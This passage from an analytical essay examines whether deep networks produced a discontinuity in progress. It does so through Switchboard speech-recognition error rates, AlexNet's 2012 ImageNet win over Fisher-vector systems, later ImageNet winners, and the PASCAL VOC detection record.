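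The deep network's relative advantage falls from 41% in the first row to 20% in the last. Seide and colleagues warned against the 41% figure because HLDA and discriminative training were well-understood standard techniques. Their network did not yet include the relabelling and the sparser weights. Adding those and its own speaker transformation brought its word error rate to 15.5%, 24% below the adapted GMM-HMM. In their conclusion, they claim a reduction of more than 30% over a GMM-HMM with VTLN, but their Hub5'00 error rates of 21.5% and 16.1% give a reduction of 25%.

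On the Fisher calls, adaptation lowered the network's error from 18.5% to 16.9%, 9% below that of the laboratory's best older system. The network therefore took a clear lead within the same year, still using only 309 hours of speech.

In *Sequence-discriminative training of deep neural networks* (2013), Veselý, Ghoshal and colleagues then addressed the other difference by giving both types of system the same 300 hours of speech and the same speaker-adapted measurements. They worked at universities in Brno, Edinburgh and Baltimore and released their code, so their results are also an independent check.

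- With sequence training on neither side, the GMM-HMM scored 21.2% on Hub5'00 and the network 14.2%, a 33% relative reduction.
- With sequence training for the GMM-HMM only, as in 2011, the scores were 18.6% and 14.2%, a reduction of 24%.
- With sequence training on both sides, they were 18.6% and 12.6%, a reduction of 32%.

The two flaws in the original comparison had roughly cancelled each other out. Hub5'00 was again the development set, but on Hub5'01, a separate test that included cell-phone calls, the error fell from 24.6% to 18.0%, a 27% relative reduction. The relative reduction was also 27% on the CallHome half of Hub5'00, which consists of calls between friends and relatives.

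IBM had meanwhile reported similar benefits in *Scalable minimum Bayes risk training of deep neural network acoustic models* (Kingsbury, Sainath and Soltau, 2012), which found that sequence training cut the error of networks by 7% to 13% on Switchboard and on noisy Arabic speech. The best Switchboard network had a word error rate of 16.4% on the Fisher half of RT03S. *Improvements to deep convolutional neural networks for LVCSR* (Sainath, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2013) put the gains from deep networks at 10% to 30% across speech tasks of various sizes. The 33% gain on Switchboard was therefore among the largest, and is a poor guide to how much networks improved speech recognition in general.

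In a 2013 conference talk, Seide described the improvement, by then more than 40% for speaker-independent recognition, as "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field. The refinement experiment partly supports him, since replacing the GMM with a deep network cut the error by 41%, more than all the listed GMM-HMM refinements combined. His claim depends heavily on the restriction to speaker-independent recognition, however, because competitive systems did adapt to speakers.

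### Switchboard scores from 1995 to 2017

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reviews two decades of work on Switchboard. The next table combines its figures with later results. The tests changed over the years, so the early scores are only roughly comparable with the later ones.

| Year | System | Word error rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
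| 1995 | IBM, HMM | 43% | an early Switchboard test |
| 2000 | Cambridge University, GMM-HMM | 19.3% | 2000 evaluation |
| 2004 | IBM, GMM-HMM | 15.2% | 2004 evaluation (RT'04) |
| 2011 | Microsoft, first deep network | 16.1% | Hub5'00 |
| 2013 | Veselý and colleagues, sequence-trained network | 12.6% | Hub5'00 |
| 2014 | IBM, combined networks | 10.4% | Hub5'00 |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | Hub5'00 |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | Hub5'00 |
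| 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | Hub5'00 |

Engineered systems made the fastest early progress, more than halving the error between 1995 and 2000. Saon and colleagues note that the Cambridge team attributed its result to "careful engineering". Progress then slowed, and Saon and colleagues call 2004 the height of GMM technology. The next seven years look like a plateau, although this may partly reflect a loss of interest, since the NIST test sets from 2002 to 2004 had gone unused for more than a decade by 2017.

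The 2004 record was probably better than it looks in the table, because RT'04 is harder than Hub5'00. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that one of its simpler networks scored 8.0% on Hub5'00 and 11.0% on RT'04. At that ratio, IBM's 15.2% in 2004 would correspond to about 11% on Hub5'00. The conversion is crude, since the ratio could well be different for a GMM-HMM. But if it is roughly right, no network in the table beat the best engineered system until 2013 or 2014.

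Deep networks immediately made that level easier for laboratories to reach. The 2015 IBM paper says they had "levelled the playing field", with several groups reaching 12% to 14% using much simpler systems than IBM's 2004 entry.

After 2011, the word error rate on Hub5'00 fell by about 17% a year, from 16.1% to 5.1% in six years. That was faster than the average of about 11% a year from 1995 to 2004, but close to the rate of about 15% a year between 1995 and 2000. The networks brought progress back to roughly its late-1990s pace after a slow decade.

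Hub5'00 may also exaggerate the later progress, because of the overlapping speakers and because so many groups tuned systems on it. IBM's 2017 researchers shared this worry and went back to the neglected test sets. Their best system had an error rate of 5.5% on Hub5'00 but about 8% on RT'04. IBM's rate in 2004 was 15.2%, so it fell by an average of about 5% a year between 2004 and 2017. That average covers both the plateau and the recovery, and it is slower than the decade before.

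No single advance after 2011 was as large as replacing the GMM. *Training variance and performance evaluation of neural networks in speech* (2016) reports that early reductions were up to 33%, but that reductions of around 5% had become much more typical, even after extensive tuning. Many of these small gains added up. IBM lowered its 2015 system's word error rate from 9.3% to 8.0% by using better models of which words tend to follow each other and a slightly wider search, without changing the network that processed the sound.

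Microsoft's later systems also combined gains from several techniques. In one set of experiments, a plain deep network had a word error rate of 13.4% on Hub5'00. Adding information about the speaker reduced it to 11.5%, and adding sequence training reduced it further to 10.2%. Convolutional and recurrent networks with the same additions scored between 8.5% and 8.9%. The rest of the improvement came from neural language models and from combining many systems. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, reported 6.9% for their best single system and 6.2% for the combination, so the final scores overstate what any one network achieved.

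A month later, the same group lowered its error rate to 5.8% in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) and claimed parity with professional transcribers, whose error rate it had measured at 5.9%. The IBM researchers rejected the claim because their own best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1%, and because speakers who appeared in both the training and test data made the machines look more accurate than they were.

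Xiong, Wu and colleagues reached a word error rate of 5.1% in August 2017, as reported in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*. Progress on the benchmark then slowed again. According to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), the best published score five years later was 4.3%, and the researchers who reported it acknowledged optimising settings on the test set.

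### How far ahead of the trend was the network?

The table below uses the logarithm of the error rate to convert the 2011 gain into years of earlier progress. It shows the result for two periods, 1995 to 2004, when the error rate fell by about 11% a year, and 2000 to 2004, when it fell by about 6% a year.

| Comparison | Old and new error | Years of progress at 11% a year | Years of progress at 6% a year |
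|---|---|---|---|
| Same 309 hours, no adaptation (RT03S, Fisher) | 27.4% → 18.5% | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Both adapted, 2011 (Hub5'00) | 20.4% → 16.4% | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Both adapted and sequence-trained, 2013 (Hub5'00) | 18.6% → 12.6% | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Best older system (RT03S, Fisher) | 18.6% → 18.5% | under 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Best older system (Hub5'00) | 17.1% → 16.1% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The matched comparisons have no elapsed years to subtract, because the same researchers built both systems at about the same time. These rows therefore measure the gain from the network itself, which was equivalent to between two and seven years of ordinary progress. Even the highest figure is below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

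The higher figures are probably overestimates. The 6% annual rate comes from comparing a score on the 2000 test with one on the harder 2004 test, which understates the progress between them. If IBM's 2004 system would have scored about 11% on the older test, the error was falling by about 13% a year, and the headline 33% reduction equaled a little under three years of progress at that rate.

The network was at most a year ahead of the laboratory's best older system, and it was behind on the cell-phone calls. Subtracting the time since Microsoft built that system would reduce the lead further. Using the plateau after 2004 as the trend instead would make even a tiny improvement count as decades of progress, because there was almost no yearly progress to divide by.

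The network compares least favourably with the field's record. If errors had kept falling by 6% a year after IBM's 15.2% in 2004, the best system would have reached about 10% by 2011. The new network's error rate that year was 16.1% on an easier test, and IBM's networks did not reach 10.4% until 2014.

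## ImageNet 2012: the winning result and what it beat

The first deep network for Switchboard only roughly matched the best older system in its own laboratory, but in image recognition the deep network's lead was much larger. At the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, had a top-5 error of 16.4%, while the best engineered entry had 26.2%. A year later, the best engineered system had reached 22.4% on the same photographs, so about 60% of AlexNet's lead remained.

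### The first three contests

The photographs came from web search engines, and paid online workers checked that each one showed the object on its label. Russakovsky and colleagues rechecked 1,500 test photographs and found five wrong labels, far too few to explain a gap of ten points. Teams had about 1.2 million training photographs and another 50,000 labelled "validation" photographs for adjusting their settings.

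| Year | Teams | Winner | Top-5 error | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | NEC and two US universities | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | 4 | Xerox | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | 6 | University of Toronto | 16.4% | 26.2% |

The earlier winners had also led by more than five points, so wide margins were normal in this small field. AlexNet's lead was a little under twice as large as theirs.

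The challenge always had 1,000 classes, but the organisers changed some of them. In 2011 they replaced 321, including some with no clear outline, such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the years comparable because the amount of data hardly changed.

Xerox's scores suggest that the 2012 test was somewhat harder for engineered systems. According to ImageNet's official results, Xerox's 2012 team, which included researchers from the French institute INRIA, said that better training had improved its validation results by about 2% over the previous year's method. Yet its test error was 27.1%, up from Xerox's winning 25.8% in 2011. The best engineered score therefore probably got slightly worse in 2012 because the classes changed, not because the methods had stopped improving.

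### How the engineered systems worked

All five of AlexNet's rivals in 2012 used Fisher vectors, which summarise a photograph by how its small patches differ from typical patches. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Devil in the Details*, describe a typical version:

1. **Describe the patches.** The system takes overlapping patches at several sizes from all over the photograph. It summarises each one with SIFT, a list of 128 numbers that record the strength and direction of changes in brightness. It then compresses the list to 80 numbers.
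2. **Learn what patches usually look like.** It fits a mixture of 256 bell-shaped curves to patches from the training photographs. This is the same kind of Gaussian mixture that older speech recognisers used for sounds.
3. **Compare the photograph with the mixture.** For each curve k, it calculates two sets of numbers:

   uₖ = 1 ÷ (N√wₖ) × Σᵢ qᵢₖ (xᵢ − μₖ) ÷ σₖ

   vₖ = 1 ÷ (N√(2wₖ)) × Σᵢ qᵢₖ [((xᵢ − μₖ) ÷ σₖ)² − 1]

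An engineered system of the kind that the 2012 winner beat describes each patch of a photograph with 80 numbers, then compares the patches with 256 bell curves, each with its own weight, centre and spread. Using the probability that each patch belongs to each curve, it calculates one set of numbers showing whether the patches lie to one side of the curve's centre and another showing whether they are more spread out than usual. This gives 2 × 256 × 80 = 40,960 numbers. The system takes the square root of each number's size, keeps its sign, and scales the whole list to a standard length, which stops a repeated texture, such as brickwork, from dominating the result. To record position, it does this for eight regions (the whole photograph, three strips and four quarters), giving 327,680 numbers. Some systems instead attach each patch's coordinates to its description, which takes far less space.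 For each class, a linear support vector machine learns one weight for every number and uses the weighted sum as the class's score. The five classes with the highest scores are the system's five guesses.

The labels affect only the last step. People designed the descriptors, and the mixture is fitted to the patches without using the labels. More labelled photographs can therefore improve the final weights but not the patch descriptions.

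The best Xerox and INRIA entry in 2012 used about a million numbers per photograph, half for SIFT and half for colour. At four bytes each, those numbers would take up about five terabytes for the whole training set, so the team compressed them. Its smaller entry, with 64,000 numbers per photograph, had an error of 33.4%, compared with 27.1% for the large one. The two entries also combined SIFT and colour differently, but most of the improvement probably came from size, so the engineered systems were also getting better as they grew.

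### What AlexNet combined

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) describes a network with eight layers and 60 million weights. The network takes the pixels' colour values as input, and training adjusts all the layers together, so the labels affect even the first filters.

The first five layers are convolutional. The first slides 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, across the image in steps of four pixels. The other four apply smaller filters to the previous layer's output. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so these five layers contain only about 4% of the network's weights. Even so, removing any one of them made the results worse. Three fully connected layers follow, and the last gives a probability for each of the 1,000 classes.

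Similar networks had already set records on CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign recognition. The difficulty was training a much larger one in a reasonable time without it memorising the training photographs.

Rectified units made training faster. A rectified unit outputs max(0, x), where x is the weighted sum of its inputs. Older units used curves such as tanh, which flatten when x is large, so changing the weights has little effect and learning slows down. On CIFAR-10, a small network with rectified units reached 25% training error six times faster than one with tanh units.

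The network did not fit in the memory of one GTX 580, the graphics card the IDSIA team had used for traffic signs. Krizhevsky and colleagues split it across two cards, which exchanged information only at certain layers. Training one network took five to six days. Their contest entry averaged the predictions of five networks, so a single pair of cards would have needed about a month.

To discourage the network from memorising the photographs, the researchers trained it on random 224-pixel squares cut from photographs 256 pixels square, and on mirror images of those squares. This technique, called data augmentation, gave 2,048 variants of each photograph, though the variants were very similar. The researchers also shifted the colours slightly to imitate different lighting. For a test photograph, the network averaged its predictions over ten such squares.

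They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the fully connected layers with a probability of one half each time the network processes a training photograph. A unit then can't depend on any particular other unit being active. When classifying test photographs, the network uses all the units and halves their outputs to compensate.

### Which 2012 score to use

The Toronto team submitted one entry trained only on the contest data and another that also used the full ImageNet collection, which has about 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories. The next table also includes the error of a single network, which the team measured on the validation photographs.

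| AlexNet version | Training data | Top-5 error | Lead over runner-up | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Contest only | 18.2% | 8.0 points | 31% |
| Five networks, averaged | Contest only | 16.4% | 9.8 points | 37% |
| Seven networks, averaged | Contest and full collection | 15.3% | 10.9 points | 41% |

AlexNet's error rate of 16.4% is the fair one to compare with the runner-up's 26.2%, because the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, trained only on the contest data. The abstract of the AlexNet paper instead uses 15.3%, a result that relied on extra training data, which makes the lead about a percentage point too large. Russakovsky and colleagues list 16.4% as the AlexNet team's main result, and AI Impacts also uses it.

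Averaging five networks was fair, since the rivals also combined several classifiers. The Tokyo team, for instance, trained a separate classifier on each of four kinds of patch description and added their scores. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, so averaging accounts for only 1.8 points of the 9.8-point lead. On CIFAR-10 earlier that year, it had accounted for more than half of the gain.

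An independent team at the University of California, Berkeley, roughly confirmed the single-network score. Its entry in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* copied AlexNet's design and training, except for the colour shifts, and had an error of 19.2% with one network. The team thought this omission explained why its error was about one percentage point higher than AlexNet's.

### What the parts contributed

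Krizhevsky and colleagues also measured how much some of the parts reduced the error. Top-1 error in this table is the error rate when the network gets one guess per image.

| Part | Fall in top-1 error | Fall in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards, with twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
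| Colour shifts in training | over 1 point | – |

Response normalisation reduces a filter's output when neighbouring filters respond strongly at the same position. Pooling summarises small neighbourhoods of outputs, which overlap in AlexNet.

The three top-5 figures add up to 2.7 points, though the parts' combined effect might be larger or smaller. Even without those parts, the network would probably have won easily.

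The paper gives no comparable figures for dropout or random cropping, reporting only that the network overfitted substantially if either was removed, meaning that it did much better on training photographs than on new ones. It gives no error figure for rectified units either, but Krizhevsky and colleagues considered them the most important of the design's unusual features because they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units. How much of the lead came from the network's basic design and how much from the techniques that made it trainable is therefore mostly unclear. A large convolutional network might have done much worse without these techniques.

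### How strong was the runner-up?

Three teams using engineered features finished within one percentage point of each other in 2012, with error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%. One included researchers from Xerox, the previous year's winner, and another came from the University of Oxford. All three systems are unlikely to have been badly tuned. But they used the same basic method, so their similar results don't show that engineered features could do no better.

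AlexNet's lead was too large to be due to luck with the test photographs. It classified about 9,750 more of the 100,000 photographs correctly than the runner-up, the Tokyo team. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated how much each error rate would vary with a different sample of photographs, and their 99.9% confidence intervals were 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the Tokyo team. ImageNet's analysis of the 2012 entries also found that AlexNet beat the runner-up in nearly every category, so the new dog breeds did not decide the contest.

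Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a single network on the 2010 photographs, whose labels the organisers had since released. Its error was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published system, which used Fisher vectors. This is a relative reduction of 34%, on a test that predates the change to more dog breeds. AlexNet had no advantage from averaging here, because it was a single network and the published system combined two classifiers.

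With only one guess per photograph, AlexNet's error rate was 37.5% and the other system's was 45.7%, a relative reduction of 18%. AlexNet's lead of 8.2 percentage points was close to its 8.7-point lead on the top-5 score, but the relative reduction was only about half as large because both systems made many more errors. AlexNet cut errors by more than a third only on the top-5 score.

The network improved during development. An older abstract of the paper, still on the conference website, reports an error rate of 18.9% on the 2010 photographs for a slightly different version, 1.9 points higher than the final result. Even that version was 6.8 points ahead of the Fisher vector system, so late tuning explains only a small part of the lead.

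### Engineered systems a year later

The contest used the same test photographs in 2013. The next table shows how far some engineered systems had improved.

| Team and method | Top-5 error, 2012 | Top-5 error, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| University of Tokyo, Fisher vectors | 26.2% | 24.4% |
| Oxford, Fisher vectors, then a deep Fisher network | 27.0% | 23.1% |
| National University of Singapore, extended older pipeline | – | 22.4% |

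The Oxford system stacked one layer of Fisher vectors on another, an idea taken from neural networks, and used the labels to learn how to compress the numbers passed between them. It was therefore partly learned, although it still started from SIFT and colour descriptors. The Singapore system was closer to the older pipeline. It used support vector machines and a richer description of how each photograph's patches differed from the usual mixture.

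These results show that engineered features could do better than the 2012 runner-up. The improvement of 3.8 points in a year was larger than the 2.4 points between the winners of 2010 and 2011. But the teams using engineered features had had another year with the same training and validation photographs, and they could learn from AlexNet's success.

Copying AlexNet's general design did not guarantee a better score than the Fisher vector systems of 2012. In 2013, teams from Orange Labs in Beijing and a Chinese government research institute entered convolutional networks with errors of 25.2% and 26.2%, about the same as those systems. The second team had trained a smaller network for only two days. AlexNet's result therefore depended on size and careful training as well as the choice of method.

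### The same augmentation for both methods

None of the Fisher vector teams in 2012 mentioned using data augmentation, which Krizhevsky and colleagues considered essential for their network. Chatfield and colleagues therefore applied the same cropping and mirroring to both methods.

This test used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of about 10,000 photographs with 20 object classes. For each class, a system ranks the test photographs by how likely they are to contain the object, and it scores higher when the photographs that do contain it are ranked first. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these scores over the classes, with a maximum of 100.

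| Method | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Improved Fisher vectors | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| Medium-sized convolutional network | 77.0 | 79.9 |
| Network similar to AlexNet | – | 77.4 |

Augmentation helped the Fisher vectors and the medium-sized network by nearly the same amount, so the gap between them stayed at about 12 points. The network most like AlexNet was 9.4 points ahead of the augmented Fisher vectors. Chatfield and colleagues also added colour information to the Fisher vectors, but this made almost no difference once they used augmentation.

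The test used the same augmentation for both methods but different training data. The networks had first trained on the 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs, while the Fisher vectors used only about 5,000 from PASCAL VOC, so some of the gap may come from the extra data. The ImageNet contest is better evidence of whether the extra data explains the gap, because both methods had the same labelled photographs.

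Augmentation also took much more computing time with Fisher vectors. On one processor core, Chatfield and colleagues needed about 120 seconds per photograph for the augmented Fisher vectors and 2.4 seconds for the network's features. At 120 seconds each, ImageNet's training photographs would take one core nearly five years, or a hundred cores about 18 days. A well-equipped team could have done this in 2012, but it would have been a large job.

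### How much of the lead remains

AlexNet's five networks still beat Singapore's 22.4% error rate by 6.0 points, but the relative reduction in error falls from 37% to 27%. A single network beats it by 4.2 points, a relative reduction of 19%.

On PASCAL VOC, augmentation closed about 8% of the gap between the Fisher vectors' score and a perfect score. If it had also removed 8% of the Singapore system's errors, that system's error rate would have fallen to 20.7%. AlexNet would still have led by 4.3 points with five networks and by 2.5 with one. This is a crude estimate, because mAP is not an error rate and the Singapore system may already have used some augmentation.

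But in these comparisons, only the engineered side has the benefit of two more years of ideas. Chatfield and colleagues trained a network similar to AlexNet that had an ImageNet error of 16.7% without any averaging, compared with AlexNet's 18.2%. They thought the improvement probably came from taking crops from the whole photograph and not just its centre. Their network's error was 5.7 points lower than the Singapore system's, a relative reduction of 25%. The best single network in the 2013 contest had an error of 12.5%, so the engineered systems were still about ten points behind when they reached 22.4%.

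## Image recognition before and after 2012: one step or a steeper slope

AlexNet clearly beat the engineered systems of its time. It is harder to say how far it departed from the earlier rate of progress, because the ImageNet contest had run only twice before. The winning error fell by about 40% a year for another three years, so 2012 looks more like the first year of faster progress than a single step.

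### AI Impacts' calculation

AI Impacts uses the first three winning error rates, 28.2%, 25.8% and 16.4%. It divides the second drop by the first, then subtracts the year between the last two contests.

| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Second gain ÷ first | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| log₂(1 ÷ error) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
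| 1 ÷ error | 0.330 | 2.222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Rounded, these match AI Impacts' published figures, and all fall short of its ten-year threshold.

Every figure in the last column depends on a single gain of 2.4 points. If the 2010 winner had scored 27.0%, the earlier gain would have been half as large, and AlexNet would have been 6.8, 9.0 or 11.9 years ahead. A lead of 11.9 years would count as a moderate discontinuity. If the 2010 winner had scored 30.6%, the earlier gain would have doubled, and AlexNet would have been only 1.0, 1.7 or 2.7 years ahead. Differences of this size could easily have arisen by accident, because many of the classes changed between the two contests and entries fell from 35 to 15, according to Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*.

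Individual teams were improving much faster than the winning score. Russakovsky and colleagues list Xerox's error as 33.6% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and the University of Tokyo's as 44.6%, 36.0% and 26.2% in the first three contests. These teams were partly catching up, so their pace overstates how quickly the best score could have improved. Still, a gain of eight to ten points in a year was not unusual for one team, and AlexNet's stood out because it was measured from the best existing score.

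The engineered systems' error fell from 26.2% in 2012 to 22.4% in 2013, which gives another rate of improvement, this time on an unchanged test. At that rate, they would have needed 2.6 years from 2012 to reach AlexNet's 16.4% on the raw scale, 3.0 years on the logarithmic scale and 3.5 on the reciprocal scale. The rate still comes from a single interval, and the teams could learn from AlexNet, but about three years seems a better estimate of AlexNet's lead than six.

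### The winners after 2012

The next table extends the record to 2017, the classification contest's final year. The 2015 score comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), and the last two come from *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017). The final column repeats AI Impacts' logarithmic calculation for each year, always using the rate from 2010 to 2011.

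| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Relative reduction | Years ahead of the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | – |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.42% | 9.4 | 36% | 4.1 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74% | 4.7 | 29% | 2.8 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 5.1 | 43% | 5.4 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 46% | 6.0 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% | 1.0 |
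| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% | 2.2 |

By 2017 the error had fallen to 2.25%. If 2012 had been a single step, the error would have gone back to falling by about 9% a year and would have been roughly 10.5%. It fell by an average of 40% a year from 2012 to 2015, slightly more than in 2012 itself, and by 21% a year after that. The 2014 and 2015 results were further ahead of the old rate than AlexNet was. AI Impacts generally requires two surprising results in a row before it assumes a faster trend. The second came in 2013, so even a cautious observer had good evidence of a change a year after AlexNet.

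In raw percentage points, the record looks more like one step than a steeper slope, because 2012 has by far the largest fall and the later ones mostly shrink. Progress of 2.4 points a year from AlexNet's score would have brought the error to 4.4% by 2017, fairly close to the real result. But raw points understate progress once errors are this low. The logarithmic scale is the better guide here, though the case for a steeper slope depends on choosing it.

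The date of the largest jump also depends on the task. ImageNet had a second contest, using the same photographs, in which a system had to draw a box around the object as well as name it. The winner's error rate in that contest fell by only 20% in 2012, from 42.5% to 34.2%. The largest drop came in 2015, when the rate fell by 64%, from 25.3% in 2014 to about 9%.

Annual contests also make progress look more abrupt than it is. *Batch Normalization* (February 2015) reported an error of 4.82% and cited another group's 4.94%. The 46% fall in error between the 2014 and 2015 contests therefore came in at least three steps, of 26%, 2% and 26%. The 4.94% and 4.82% results were already below 5.1%, the error of the better of two trained people whom Russakovsky and colleagues tested, although *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet with passing that mark first.

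### More teams, deeper networks and more computing

Progress may have sped up partly because more people took part. The number of entries across all ImageNet tasks rose from 29 in 2012 to 81 in 2013 and 172 in 2016. With more attempts, the best score tends to improve even if the typical one does not. But nine teams beat AlexNet's contest score in 2013, so the gains were not confined to one lucky entry, and the winner, Clarifai, listed a single contributor. In 2017 the number of entries fell to 115, yet the lowest error rate dropped by a larger proportion than it had the year before.

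AlexNet's success also gave the newcomers a method to copy. Most entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks. One Chinese government institute entered a hastily trained network that year and had an error of 26.2%. In 2017 it came second with an error of 2.48%.

Networks became much deeper over the same period. AlexNet had eight layers, Oxford's 2014 runner-up, VGG, had up to 19, and ResNet had 152. But simply adding layers had stopped working. Kaiming He and colleagues, who developed ResNet, trained plain networks with 18 and 34 layers, and the deeper one did worse even on its own training photographs, so overfitting was not the cause. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input along unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

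ResNet makes the solution easy to find by adding a shortcut around every few layers:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input to a group of layers, F(x) is what those layers compute, and y is the output. The layers only have to learn a correction to x. If no correction is useful, F(x) can shrink towards zero and the input passes through.

| Network | Top-1 error, 18 layers | Top-1 error, 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
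| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With shortcuts | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The shortcuts, which added no weights, made almost no difference to the error at 18 layers but cut it by 3.5 points at 34. Depth therefore helped a lot, but only once researchers had found a way to train deeper networks.

The effect of computing power is harder to separate out. The 152-layer ResNet, which brought the largest relative reduction in error in the series, used 11.3 billion multiply-and-add operations per photograph, while the largest version of VGG, a leading network of the previous year, used 19.6 billion. SENet's main addition rescales each filter's output according to the content of the whole image. Adding this to a 50-layer ResNet increased computing by only 0.26% and brought its accuracy close to that of a 101-layer ResNet.

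These figures cover one pass over one photograph. They leave out the computation used for training, averaging several networks and running failed experiments, which probably grew as more laboratories joined in. Better design clearly accounts for part of the faster rate, but these figures don't show how much of the rest came from using more computation.

### Whether the gains were real

By 2017 researchers had been reusing the same photographs for five years and could have tuned their networks to quirks of that set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested this by collecting new photographs with the original procedure. Accuracy dropped on the new set, but the networks stayed in almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old photographs corresponded to more than one point on the new ones. The later networks lost the least accuracy, which is strong evidence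 that the progress was real, because they should have lost the most if their scores had come from tuning to the old set.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem for the last few winners. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked ImageNet's validation photographs and found about 12% of the labels incorrect. Russakovsky and colleagues had found errors in only 0.3% of the test photographs they checked, so the two groups probably applied different standards. If the test set is as flawed as the validation set, a system with a top-5 error of 2.25% must have included the wrong official label among its guesses for at least four in five of the mislabelled photographs. Some of these guesses are reasonable, since a mislabelled terrier may closely resemble the breed on its label. But *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that some recent gains came from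 fitting peculiarities of the labelling process. Gains on the original labels also translated less reliably into gains on corrected labels for newer networks than for older ones.

This hardly affects AlexNet's ten-point lead or the falls of three to five points that followed, but it matters more for the gains of 0.6 and 0.7 points in 2016 and 2017. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reported that non-expert annotators could not, on average, distinguish the best networks' answers from the official labels by then. The slowdown after 2015 may therefore partly reflect the limits of the benchmark.

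### PASCAL VOC, a longer record

Object detection has a longer record from before neural networks. In PASCAL VOC's detection contest, systems had to find and draw boxes around objects such as sheep, bottles and buses. *Object detection, deep learning, and R-CNNs*, University of Washington lecture slides partly by the detection researcher Ross Girshick, lists the best mean average precision for each year.

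| Year | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 17% | 23% | 28% | 37% | 41% | 41% | 53% | 62% |
| Method | engineered | engineered | engineered | engineered | engineered | engineered | R-CNN | R-CNN |

The object detection score more than doubled in the five years before 2012 or 2013, although *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a short blog post from Entropic Thoughts, describes detection as improving then "after years of nothing". Most of the engineered systems used a deformable parts model, which matches a template of the whole object and smaller templates for its parts, and lets the parts shift a little. Later winners added more and more kinds of features to it, until the score stopped rising in 2012.

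R-CNN (region-based convolutional network) ended the plateau. An existing algorithm proposes regions of the photograph that might contain an object, a convolutional network turns each region into a list of features, and a support vector machine for each class scores those features. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) reported 53.3% on the 2012 test, a relative improvement of more than 30% over the previous best.

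Six earlier scores should make the trend easier to establish than on ImageNet, but the answer still depends on which years are used to define it. In this table, R-CNN's gain is taken to be 12 points, made one year after the 2012 contest.

| Earlier period | Points a year | R-CNN's gain in years of progress | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2010 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 2007–2012 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
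| 2010–2012 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

R-CNN was a year and a half ahead of the trend over the whole record. But if the pace of 2007 to 2010 had continued, the best score would have reached 57% in 2013 and 64% in 2014, slightly above what R-CNN achieved. Neural networks therefore returned detection roughly to its earlier trend after two slow years, much as they did on Switchboard.

The early scores are not perfectly comparable because the organisers released entirely new photographs every year until 2008 and only then began adding to the existing set, as Everingham, Eslami and colleagues explain in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. But engineered methods produced the rise from 28% to 37% after that change, and this rise was three-quarters as large as R-CNN's gain.

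The size of R-CNN's improvement also depends on the baseline. Girshick and colleagues considered its most relevant rival to be an engineered system that used the same region proposals. On the 2010 test, that system scored 35.1% and R-CNN scored 53.7%, a relative improvement of 53%. The comparison is useful for judging the network's features because both systems examined the same regions, but it overstates the advance over the best existing detector.

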